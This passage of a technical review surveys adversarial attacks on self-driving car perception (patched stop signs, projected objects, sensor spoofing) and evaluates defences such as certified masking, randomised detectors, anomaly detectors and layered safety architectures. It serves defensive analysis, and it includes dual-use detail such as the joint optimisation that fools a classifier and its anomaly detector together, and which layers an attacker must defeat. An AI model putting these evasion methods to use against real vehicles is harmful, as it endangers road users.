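Chen and colleagues describe no adaptive attack on any of these defences, and earlier research gives good reason to expect worse results against one.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference. Seven mainly obstructed the attacker's search for inputs that fool the model. Rounding the pixel values, for example, means that a slight change in colour often has no effect on the output, so the attacker cannot tell which direction to search in, but the model's errors remain. The researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations when calculating the direction, and averaged over any random choices. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

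The defences they defeated included random resizing and padding, and a set of image transformations such as JPEG compression. The recent driving studies still use both methods, which is reasonable for comparison, but their earlier defeat makes these methods poor candidates for a car.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such tests. Designers have little incentive to break their own work, and an attack may fail only because the search was poor. A convincing evaluation therefore needs an attack built for that defence, preferably by someone else.

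### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence avoids this contest for a limited class of attacks, because its designers prove that no attack in that class can succeed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a proof for image classifiers attacked with a single square patch. It covers parts of the picture with masks and works with any classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still calls *PatchCleanser* the state of the art among certified patch defences for single-label classifiers.

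Suppose the classifier receives a picture of a stop sign, 224 pixels wide and high. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, makes it answer "speed limit 45". The defence does not know where the patch is, so it needs a set of masks that covers every possible position. The designer chooses the step s between masks and the mask width m as follows:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

Here n is the width of the picture, p is the width of the largest patch the designer wants to resist, and k is the number of masks in each row and column. The brackets mean rounding up. With six masks in each direction, s is 33 pixels and m is 64. The resulting 36 masks overlap enough that any patch up to 32 pixels wide fits entirely under at least one of them.

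The program first applies each of the 36 masks separately and runs the classifier on each masked picture. If the original picture is unaltered, all 36 labels usually agree, and the program returns that label. In this example, 33 masks leave the patch effective, and the classifier outputs "speed limit 45". Two masks hide the whole patch and produce "stop", and one hides part of it and happens to produce "yield".

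The majority label may be wrong, so the program checks the minority labels. It keeps the mask that led to "yield" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. At least one of these hides the patch and changes the label to "stop", so the labels disagree and the program rejects "yield". It then repeats the check with a mask that led to "stop". That mask already hides the patch, so every label is "stop", and the program returns "stop". It would return the majority label only if every minority label failed this check.

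The proof rests on one condition. The classifier must label the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks:

f( x · m₁ · m₂ ) = y  for all m₁ and m₂

With 36 masks, there are 666 different combinations. If the condition holds, at least one mask in the first round gives the correct label, and that label always passes the second round. A wrong label never passes, because one of the second-round masks always hides the patch and restores the correct label.

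If a picture passes the test, no single square patch up to 32 pixels wide can change the program's answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever the attacker places it. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model and every mask. But the test needs the unaltered picture and its correct label, and a car approaching a sign has neither. Developers can therefore report the share of test pictures that pass, but they cannot certify the program's answer for a sign on the road.

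On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 62.1% of the pictures passed for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended classifier. With only ten classes, 96.4% passed. This suggests that a sign classifier with few classes might also do well, although none of the six datasets consisted of road signs.

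Fewer pictures pass when patches are larger or more numerous. With a patch 64 pixels wide, 46.1% of the ImageNet pictures passed, and with one half the picture's width, only 20.5% did. In a test on 500 pictures, 63.2% passed with one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% with two patches covering 1% each, which also required more masks. The effect of multiple patches matters for road signs because Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers. No such defence can handle a poster over the whole sign or a film on the camera lens that changes pixels across the picture.

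The method is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but only 44.3% of the pictures passed. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some frames of a video or running the masked copies in parallel.

### From one sign to a whole scene

*PatchCleanser* is designed for pictures with one label. If a patch hides the sign from the detector, the classifier never receives a picture to check. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended masking to detectors, to defend them against hiding attacks.

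*ObjectSeeker* draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out one side and then the other, which makes 120 partly covered images. Any line that does not cross the patch leaves one side free of it. If enough of the sign is visible on that side, the detector finds it. The designer does not have to estimate the size of the patch in advance.

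This produces many boxes for the same object, often covering only part of it. The program compares these boxes with those found in the full image. It discards a box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a full-image box of the same class, and merges the rest. An attacker can prevent the sign from being detected in the full image, but the program then keeps the boxes from the clean halves because no full-image box covers them.

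The certification test checks each object in a labelled image against every position of a patch of a given size. For every position, at least one clean half must produce a box that is certain to survive the comparison or to be replaced by another box on the same object. If an object passes, the output is guaranteed to contain a box of the right class that overlaps the object. In the main tests, any overlap counted, however small, so the box might not match the object's size and position well.

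The position of the patch made a large difference. With a patch covering 1% of the image, the better of two detectors had a guarantee for 68.0% of objects in a standard set of photographs when the patch was far from the object. This fell to 55.2% when the patch was close and 22.5% when it could lie on the object itself, as a sticker on a stop sign would.

Tests by Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. *ObjectSeeker* reduced the success rate of RP2 on stop signs only from 70.1% to 60.2%, and took almost 97 times as long as the plain detector. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics processors and further optimisation can cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image, but few cars could spare that much computing power for one camera. The defence also does not counter appearing attacks, and might even help them because it accepts a box from any half image.

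### Detectors that change with every frame

*AdROD* takes a different approach, by making it hard for the attacker to know which detector to attack. It can generate ten new detectors for every camera frame. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another network, turns random numbers into small changes to a standard detector:

Θ′ = Θ + B·A

Θ contains the original parameters of one layer, and A and B are two narrow matrices that the hypernetwork generates. Generating A and B instead of all the parameters reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The hypernetwork trains only on unattacked images, with a penalty when the detectors it generates are too similar.

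The random numbers also determine how the program shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block. Each detector learns to process its own shuffled version of the image, and the shuffling breaks up the fine structure of a patch. SysAdv, the patch designed for whole vehicles, had a success rate of 72.8% against the undefended detector. Varying the parameters alone reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone reduced it to 49.8%, and combining them reduced it to 19.5%.

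Wu and colleagues built two versions. AdROD-I runs all ten detectors on every frame. It accepts confident detections. It also accepts the uncertain detections on which the detectors disagree most, because a patch rarely fools all ten equally. AdROD-II normally runs only the standard detector and a tracker. If a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, it runs the generated detectors one after another until they recover the object.

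AdROD-I reduced the success rates of ten kinds of patches from a range of 37.5–91.3% to 8.8–28.8%. It also lowered average precision on unaltered images from 56.2% to 54.1%. In an outdoor test with a printed SysAdv patch, the undefended detector missed the stop sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. Over the whole approach from 20 metres, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

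The results were weaker in footage that a third party recorded from a vehicle at 20 km/h. The patches' success rate fell from 72–76% to 22–31% with AdROD-I and about 34% with AdROD-II. This is still a substantial improvement, but the outdoor result alone would have overstated the benefit.

On a small computer for vehicles and robots, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames a second, while AdROD-I processed 5.4. AdROD-II was about as fast as the undefended detector when there was no attack and averaged 13.9 frames a second during an attack.

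The researchers also simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without the defence, it missed far more stops as speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half, even when the researchers weakened the patch slightly by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings. With either version of *AdROD*, the car missed no stops at up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II, because that version had too little time to track the sign before it disappeared.

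These simulations assumed 20 perception updates a second, far more than AdROD-I managed on the small computer. At 5 to 10 updates a second, AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h, but AdROD-II missed more. The faster version is therefore less reliable when there is the least time to brake.

Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. Their attacker knew the whole design except the random numbers for each frame, and optimised a patch against detectors from the same hypernetwork. This raised the success rate against AdROD-I from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. In another test, the attacker also tried to make the detectors agree, so that the disagreement rule would not recover the sign, but this did no better.

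The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack became weaker when the attacker optimised against ten detectors instead of two. The patches then fooled even the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time, compared with over 60% before. The researchers say this is because one patch can hardly fool so many detectors, but their search may also have been too weak to find such a patch, which is the kind of problem Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

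The adaptive tests also left out AdROD-II's trigger, which starts the generated detectors when a sign's track is lost. If a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, there is no track to lose, so the detectors never start. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest also running the detectors at regular intervals.

### What a hardened model can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use. A hardened model can support a claim that specifies the model, the attack and the test conditions. For a certified classifier, the claim might be that at least 62.1% of a given set of test pictures keep their correct label, whatever pattern appears in a single square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. For a defence like *AdROD*, it might be that the car missed no stops at speeds up to 35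 km/h in a given simulation with a given set of patches. A better attack could overturn the second claim but not the first. Both claims would need new evidence after a software update that changed the model.

Neither claim supports the conclusion that an attack on the road will fail, or will fail with a known probability. An attacker can choose a sign that the model handles badly, use a larger patch or add a second one, so the figure of 62.1% is not the chance that a sign resists an attack. Success rates from a fixed set of patches have the same weakness. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to assume that someone will sometimes fool the hardened model, and show separately what the rest of the vehicle does when that happens.

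## Detecting an attack while the vehicle is driving

If someone fools a hardened perception model, the car may still avoid harm by detecting that something is wrong. An anomaly detector is a runtime check that flags inputs or outputs as abnormal or inconsistent. It only has to raise an alarm before the car acts on the error, without working out what an altered sign means. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that this is easier than reading the sign correctly, and false alarms cause problems even when nobody is attacking.

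### Unusual images and internal features

The most direct check looks for traces of tampering in the image, or in the values that the network computes from it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such checks. One of them compares a new image with the training images of the class that the network has chosen. Suppose the car's classifier labels a sign "speed limit 45". The anomaly detector takes the output h(x) of the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and calculates

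K(x) = (1/|X|) Σₛ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here X is the set of training images of speed limit signs, s is one of these images, and σ determines how quickly the score falls as the features become less similar. A genuine speed limit sign should resemble many of the training images and get a high score. A score below a set threshold triggers the alarm.

This check misses attacks that move the features into the normal range, which may happen even when an attack is not designed to evade the anomaly detector. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, images altered by such an attack scored as more normal than the originals 80% of the time.

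### Objects that move like something else

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues describe in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether an object's motion, rather than its pixels, fits the class the vehicle has assigned to it. It is meant to detect attacks that change an object's class. For instance, an attacker could mount a screen on the back of a car and display a pattern that makes the vehicle behind classify the car as a person, which could cause that vehicle to stop on a motorway.

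PercepGuard takes an object's class and track, a sequence of boxes, from the car's object detector and tracker. It passes only the track to a second network, trained to classify objects by how their boxes usually look and move. A pedestrian's box, for example, is tall and narrow, tends to appear near the edge of the picture and moves slowly. If the second network's class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

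On recorded drives, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks with adversarial patches and wrongly flagged at most 5% of normal tracks. When attackers who knew about PercepGuard also changed the shape of the bounding box, for example from wide to tall, detection fell to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which raised detection to 99% in simulated data. Speed helps because an object labelled as a pedestrian is suspicious if it keeps pace with a car on a fast road, even if its box is tall and narrow. In physical tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including some designed to evade it.

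PercepGuard cannot detect an attack that hides an object from the start, because there is no track to check. It also has difficulty distinguishing classes that move alike. Stop signs and speed limit signs, for example, both stand still at the roadside, so their tracks are nearly the same. Man and colleagues mention another method that suits signs better, which compares fixed attributes such as colour, text and shape. A sign labelled "stop", for instance, should be octagonal.

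### Missing shadows and conflicting sensors

A solid object blocks laser pulses, so a lidar receives no echoes from the road directly behind it. On flat ground, the length of this shadow is

s = D·h / (H − h)

where D is the distance to the object, h its height and H the height of the lidar. With a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, a child one metre tall and 10 metres away casts a shadow 12.5 metres long. If an attacker deletes the child's points, the empty strip behind them remains, and an anomaly detector can look for a shadow without an object. It can also look for an object without a shadow, because pulses pass straight through an obstacle that consists only of false echoes.

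Curran and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker may cover the shadow with false echoes. In this example, the attacker would have to fake 12.5 metres of road, which seems harder than removing the child from the lidar data. But debris 30 centimetres high leaves a shadow of only 2 metres to cover. Dark or shiny surfaces can also create gaps that look like shadows, because they return few echoes. The check cannot detect attacks on the camera, or a solid object whose shape causes an error in the lidar model, since that object's echoes and shadow are genuine.

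A cross-sensor check compares what different sensors measure in the same place. It might raise an alarm if the lidar measures a solid object in the car's path but the camera model reports none, or if the camera model reports a pedestrian where the lidar measures only flat road. The second case would expose the posters on the tarmac that make a camera-based detector report an obstacle. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses consistency across space and time to detect false sensor signals. Such comparisons need precise timing, because at 50 km/h a delay of 50 milliseconds between camera and lidar shifts the scene by about 70 centimetres, which may itself cause a false alarm.

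Lidar is of little use for checking the wording on a sign, so a cross-sensor check cannot be expected to detect that "stop" has become "speed limit 45". It also cannot detect an attack that deceives both sensors in the same way. A 3D-printed object made by Cao, Wang and colleagues misled both the camera and lidar models, although Chi and colleagues claim that camera and lidar data are too different for an adversarial input for one model to mislead both.

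### Projected objects

When someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the object detector may correctly recognise a person but wrongly treat the picture as a solid object. GhostBusters, an anomaly detector for such projections, uses separate small networks to assess the reflected light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth in and around the object's bounding box. A speed limit sign projected onto a tree would look odd because the bark shows through and signs do not normally appear on trunks. A printed sign on a proper post would probably pass because its surface is normal and its location is plausible. An attack that hides an object from the object detector leaves GhostBusters no bounding box to examine.

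Light projected into the lens needs a different check, because the false object exists only inside the camera. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* proposes looking for lens ghosts that overlap a detected object, and using consistency over space and time to discard false alarms. The method's worst-case equal error rate was 5%, meaning that it missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

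### A detector for end-to-end models

Many of these checks need boxes or tracks, which an end-to-end model may not produce. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an anomaly detector that uses only the camera images.

The first experiment measured how much camera attacks harm driving. Two driving models, TransFuser and InterFuser, drove a 1.13-kilometre route through dense traffic in closed-loop simulation in CARLA. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Another imitated the coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third made small digital changes that fill the image with ghost objects. The other sensors worked normally. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation, so 100 is perfect. The table shows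 the scores for blur.

| Frames with blur | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in eleven | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| One in four | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights when every frame was blurred. InterFuser performed better with occasional blur, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits its actions. That controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route even when there was no attack.

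The other two attacks had irregular effects. In three settings with electromagnetic interference, InterFuser scored a perfect 100, higher than its score without an attack. The paper reports one score per setting on a single route, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the collapse under continuous blur.

The anomaly detector receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers. One Transformer then checks for inconsistencies between the cameras, and another checks for inconsistencies between the two moments. A final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

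AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 recorded samples from a route not used in training. The best competing method, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate. AD² is also smaller, with 1.1 million parameters against CyberDet's 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

AD² scored perfectly on recorded images, but the test contained the same three attacks as the training. When Sahu and colleagues tried methods that look for unusual images without learning the attacks first, these recognised blur but missed every image with ghost objects. A new kind of attack might therefore go unnoticed. They did not run AD² in the driving simulations, so nobody knows whether its alarms would have prevented any of the collisions.

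They acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the anomaly detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise. The argument is plausible for blur and interference, but less convincing for the ghost objects, because an attacker who can add those already controls the pixels.

### False alarms on ordinary roads

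A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If an anomaly detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 72 false alarms an hour. A car that braked at each one would endanger the traffic behind it.

AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. Even if the samples were independent and typical of all roads, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17% at the 95% confidence level. At 20 frames a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

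The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers have altered one sign in 100,000. An anomaly detector catches 99% of altered signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. Among ten million signs, 100 are altered, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the normal signs. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

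P = d·p / ( d·p + f·(1 − p) )

where p is the share of signs that attackers have altered, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of normal signs that it wrongly flags. Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change the result. Cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 50%.

An alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still justify a mild response, such as checking with another sensor, but it cannot justify an emergency stop.

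Combining frames reduces false alarms. If the car reacts only when the detector flags three successive frames, and errors in different frames are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. At 72,000 frames an hour, that is one false alarm in about 14,000 hours of driving. A detector that flags an attack in 99% of frames would still flag three in a row 97% of the time, and waiting for two more frames takes only a tenth of a second.

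As with repeated looks at a sign, errors in successive frames are not independent, because a reflection in a shop window or a lorry with a picture of people on its side may stay in view for several seconds. If the 72 wrongly flagged frames in an hour come in runs of ten, the car has about seven such runs an hour, and the three-frame rule filters out none of them. Requiring more frames would help, but a patch may evade the anomaly detector for just as long, and each extra frame leaves less distance for braking.

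### Ten defeated detectors

These calculations assume a 99% detection rate, but an adaptive attacker tries to lower it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten anomaly detectors from seven papers on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. In their tests, the attacker either knew everything about the detector, knew only how its developers had trained it, or did not know it existed.

Even an attacker with no knowledge of the defences did much better against six of the ten than the original papers suggested, by using a stronger search. One anomaly detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. It caught 81% of those made with the stronger search, and only while wrongly flagging 28% of normal images.

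The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. The method is to search for an image x′ that fools the classifier and the anomaly detector together:

minimise over x′:  ‖x′ − x‖² + c·( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) )

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original x. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, ℓ_D is low when the anomaly detector raises no alarm, and c sets the weight of these two goals. Against the detector that monitored inner layers, the alteration had to be about a third larger than without a defence, but people still could not see it.

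Carlini and Wagner considered only one of the ten methods not completely broken. It runs the image through 30 versions of the network, each with random parts switched off, and raises an alarm if their outputs vary too much. It still detected 60% of the images altered by the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that fooled many random versions at once, and 98% of these succeeded. On the colour photographs, the necessary changes were about five times as large as without the defence but still invisible.

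Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal images. This makes results comparable, but 1% is far too high for a car. A detector checking 20 frames a second would raise 720 false alarms an hour.

Newer anomaly detectors for driving do better against adaptive attacks, at least in their designers' own tests. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that an adaptive attack on their system needs alterations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on object tracking did. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also report that their system, PhySense, withstood adaptive attacks. Both results are promising, but stronger alterations may still be practical on the road. As Man and colleagues note, no person inspects the camera images, so an attacker does not need to keep the pattern faint. The attacker is limited by what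 a printer, screen or projector can produce and by how soon someone removes the pattern.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, which is a general reason to doubt strong claims about anomaly detectors.

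The detector here is a classifier that can raise an alarm instead of giving a label. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly without raising an alarm and, for every altered version of x within distance ε, either gives the correct label or raises the alarm.

Now suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If there is no alarm, return its label.
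2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that causes no alarm, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and causes no alarm. It may find a different image x′ first, but the label will still be correct. The distance from x to x′ cannot exceed the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

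d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within distance ε of x, the detector raises an alarm whenever its label is wrong. Since x′ causes no alarm, its label must be right. A detector robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier robust at half that distance.

This does not prove that robust detection is impossible. The search in the second step would take far too long with a real neural network, so the new classifier exists only in principle. Tramèr argues that its existence should still surprise us, because the construction needs no additional training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If unlimited computation would in fact make robust classification easy, the argument is much weaker.

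Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims for 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was claimed to handle 75% of images correctly at a certain distance, while the best classifier managed only 30% at half that distance. The main reason for the implausible claims was that most of the designers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

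Another detector was claimed to resist changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can make changes that large can replace a 3 with an 8. On the road, this corresponds to covering a stop sign with a genuine speed limit sign. Examining the new sign alone could not reveal the attack, because the sign itself is normal.

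The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the inequality above, but patch size does not obey it. Suppose one small patch in the top left corner turns image A into image B, and another in the bottom right turns B into C. A single patch that turned A directly into C would have to cover almost the whole picture. Tramèr therefore leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches. We can conclude little from the reduction about stickers on signs, which may still be hard to detect.

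The proof also applies to cross-sensor checks. One can treat the camera image and the lidar points as a single input and, for an attacker who can reach only the camera, count any change to the lidar data as infinitely large. The inequality still holds, so a robust cross-sensor detector still implies a robust classifier. But that classifier also uses the lidar data, which the attacker cannot change. If the task is to tell whether a solid obstacle lies ahead, such a classifier would not be surprising, because it could rely on the lidar alone. The reduction is therefore no reason to distrust a cross-sensor check for obstacles.

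Lidar adds almost nothing when checking the wording on a sign, so detecting an attack on the wording is about as hard as with the camera alone. Detection improves with relevant information that the attacker cannot change. This is why PercepGuard improved when it received the car's speed, which a screen on the vehicle ahead cannot alter.

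## Combining defensive layers and falling back safely

Stickers on a stop sign do not change the map stored in the car, so the map can help reveal an attack that camera images alone would not. Defence in depth combines a source like this with a hardened model, other sensors, a runtime detector and a way of stopping safely. How well this protects the car depends on whether one attack can defeat several layers at once, and on what the car does after an alarm.

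### One patched stop sign, six layers

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a junction at 50 km/h. An attacker has put a patch on the stop sign, and a building hides the traffic on the crossing road. A designer could give the taxi the following layers.

| Layer | What it receives | What it can correct | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened perception model | Camera images | Many known patches | A larger patch, or one designed against this model |
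| Lidar | Echoes from the plate and post | A sign missing from the camera model's list of objects | A wrong label, because lidar cannot read the wording |
| Map | The car's estimated position | Any hidden or mislabelled sign that the map lists | Temporary signs, an outdated map, a false position |
| Anomaly detector | Images, labels and tracks | Nothing directly, but its alarm can slow the car | A steady error that passes all its checks |
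| Collision avoidance | Distances and speeds from its own sensor | A collision course with a visible road user | Traffic behind the building, and the missed stop itself |
| Fallback | Alarms from the other layers | An error that another layer has flagged but cannot resolve | Any attack that raises no alarm |

The map protects this sign best, because no pattern on the plate can change it. How much it helps depends on what the designer has the car do when the camera and map disagree. If the car stops whenever either one shows a stop sign, an attacker who wants it to drive through must defeat both. If the camera can override the map, perhaps because cities sometimes remove signs, the patch is enough. But under the first rule, a fake stop sign can stop the car by fooling only the camera.

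A temporary stop sign at roadworks is unlikely to be on the map. The hardened model and the anomaly detector both depend on the camera, and the lidar cannot read the sign, so collision avoidance is the main remaining layer the patch does not affect. Collision avoidance brakes for a crossing car only once its sensor detects the car. At 50 km/h the taxi needs about 16 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no delay, so it cannot stop in time if the other car emerges from behind the building when the taxi is 10 metres away.

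Some of these layers have been industry practice for years. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) notes that safety reports by General Motors and Waymo described duplicated critical systems, independent collision avoidance and diverse methods of perception.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of altered signs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign 1% of the time. In general, the probability is

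P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same signs. When both layers have the same miss rate p, the formula becomes p² + ρ·p(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Once one layer has missed a sign, the other misses it 55% of the time.

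Even a weak correlation between misses matters when the layers are very reliable. If two layers each miss one sign in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in 100 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, both will miss about one sign in a million.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often pairs of small neural networks failed on the same pictures. On handwritten letters, the correlation between the two networks' failures was 0.71 when both had learned from the same data, and 0.58 when the training data, architecture and starting values all differed. On small colour photographs, the corresponding correlations were 0.73 and 0.65. Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and a different architecture made hardly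 any difference. The most diverse letter networks each misread about 10% of the letters, so with a correlation of 0.58, both would misread about 6.5% of them.

The researchers could train the networks until their errors were uncorrelated, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, a crude substitute for different sensors, had less correlated errors, but the errors were still not independent. These experiments measured only ordinary errors on toy images. The exact figures do not carry over to a car, because a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit.

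Showing that two layers are nearly independent would also take an enormous amount of data. In the best case Gottschalk and colleagues consider, directly proving that a perception system causes few enough fatal accidents takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, because testers could check each one against a much less demanding limit. A correlation of 0.01 between them would raise the number to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly.

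Even a well-measured correlation between two layers' failures is a poor predictor of how often both will fail under attack, because an attacker looks for a pattern that defeats both. Designers therefore need to know which inputs to each layer an attacker can change.

### Causes that defeat several layers

Shared training data can give two models the same weaknesses, which is one reason transfer attacks work. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares safety architectures, warns that developers may build the normal perception system and its safety counterpart too closely together. It also notes that a single simplified safety model can reveal only some of the errors.

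Layers may also share a sensor. In the stop-sign design, the hardened model and the anomaly detector receive the same camera images, so a film over the lens affects both.

A single physical object can still make different sensors fail, as shown by the 3D-printed object that fooled both camera and lidar. An attacker could also saw off a stop sign. Both sensors would then correctly detect no sign, and only the map could show that one should be there.

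Several designs try to limit these common causes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines redundant learned perception and a voter with a separate path of simpler, non-AI algorithms. The voter helps when one model errs, but if a patch transfers to most of the models, the fooled models outvote the correct one. The non-AI path is therefore more useful against an attacker, at least for detecting obstacles.

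BMW's Personal Pilot L3 compares the car's state with safety limits computed separately for each sensor channel, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). If the car violates two or more of these limits, the system switches to a safe fallback path. Requiring two violations prevents a single faulty sensor from triggering the fallback. But in a car with three such channels, an attacker who hid an obstacle from two of them would prevent the switch.

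*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) places a verified safety layer beside a learned one. Its safety proof assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain. That layer may use outputs from the learned layer, but only from functions independent of the one it protects. The guarantee does not cover independent tasks such as lane detection. If the safety layer checks only for obstacles, the guarantee would not cover a misread stop sign either.

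### A sound rule with corruptible inputs

A monitor can also fail because it relies on the perception it is meant to check. This is a particular problem for safety envelopes, which are limits on distance and speed within which a car can still avoid causing a crash. A well-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

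d = [ v₁·t + ½·a·t² + (v₁ + a·t)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B ]₊

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car and t the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b or more. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose the taxi drives at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a of 2 m/s² and b of 6 m/s², the safe distance is 7 + 0.25 + 18.75 = 26 metres. When the gap falls below this, the taxi must respond and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the taxi has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B.

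The proof also requires correct measurements, as *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out. Suppose a pattern makes the stationary vehicle appear 20 metres further away, the largest shift that Bhupathiraju and colleagues achieved with a commercial stereo camera. When the taxi measures 26 metres, the true distance is 6 metres, so it crashes even though it follows the rule exactly.

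The stop sign affects the RSS calculation at the junction. RSS lets a car assume that hidden traffic will not approach unreasonably fast, but the assumed top speed is higher if that traffic is on a road with priority. If the taxi misses the stop sign, it may treat its own road as having priority. It then allows only for slow traffic from behind the building and approaches too fast. RSS still requires it to brake for a crossing car that comes into view, even if that car should have waited, but there may not be enough distance left to stop.

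*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that, under the assumptions of RSS, only sensing failures can lead to a safety incident. This helps testers concentrate on the errors that matter, such as a missed car ahead rather than a missed object 50 metres off the road. Attackers can use the same distinction to choose which errors to cause.

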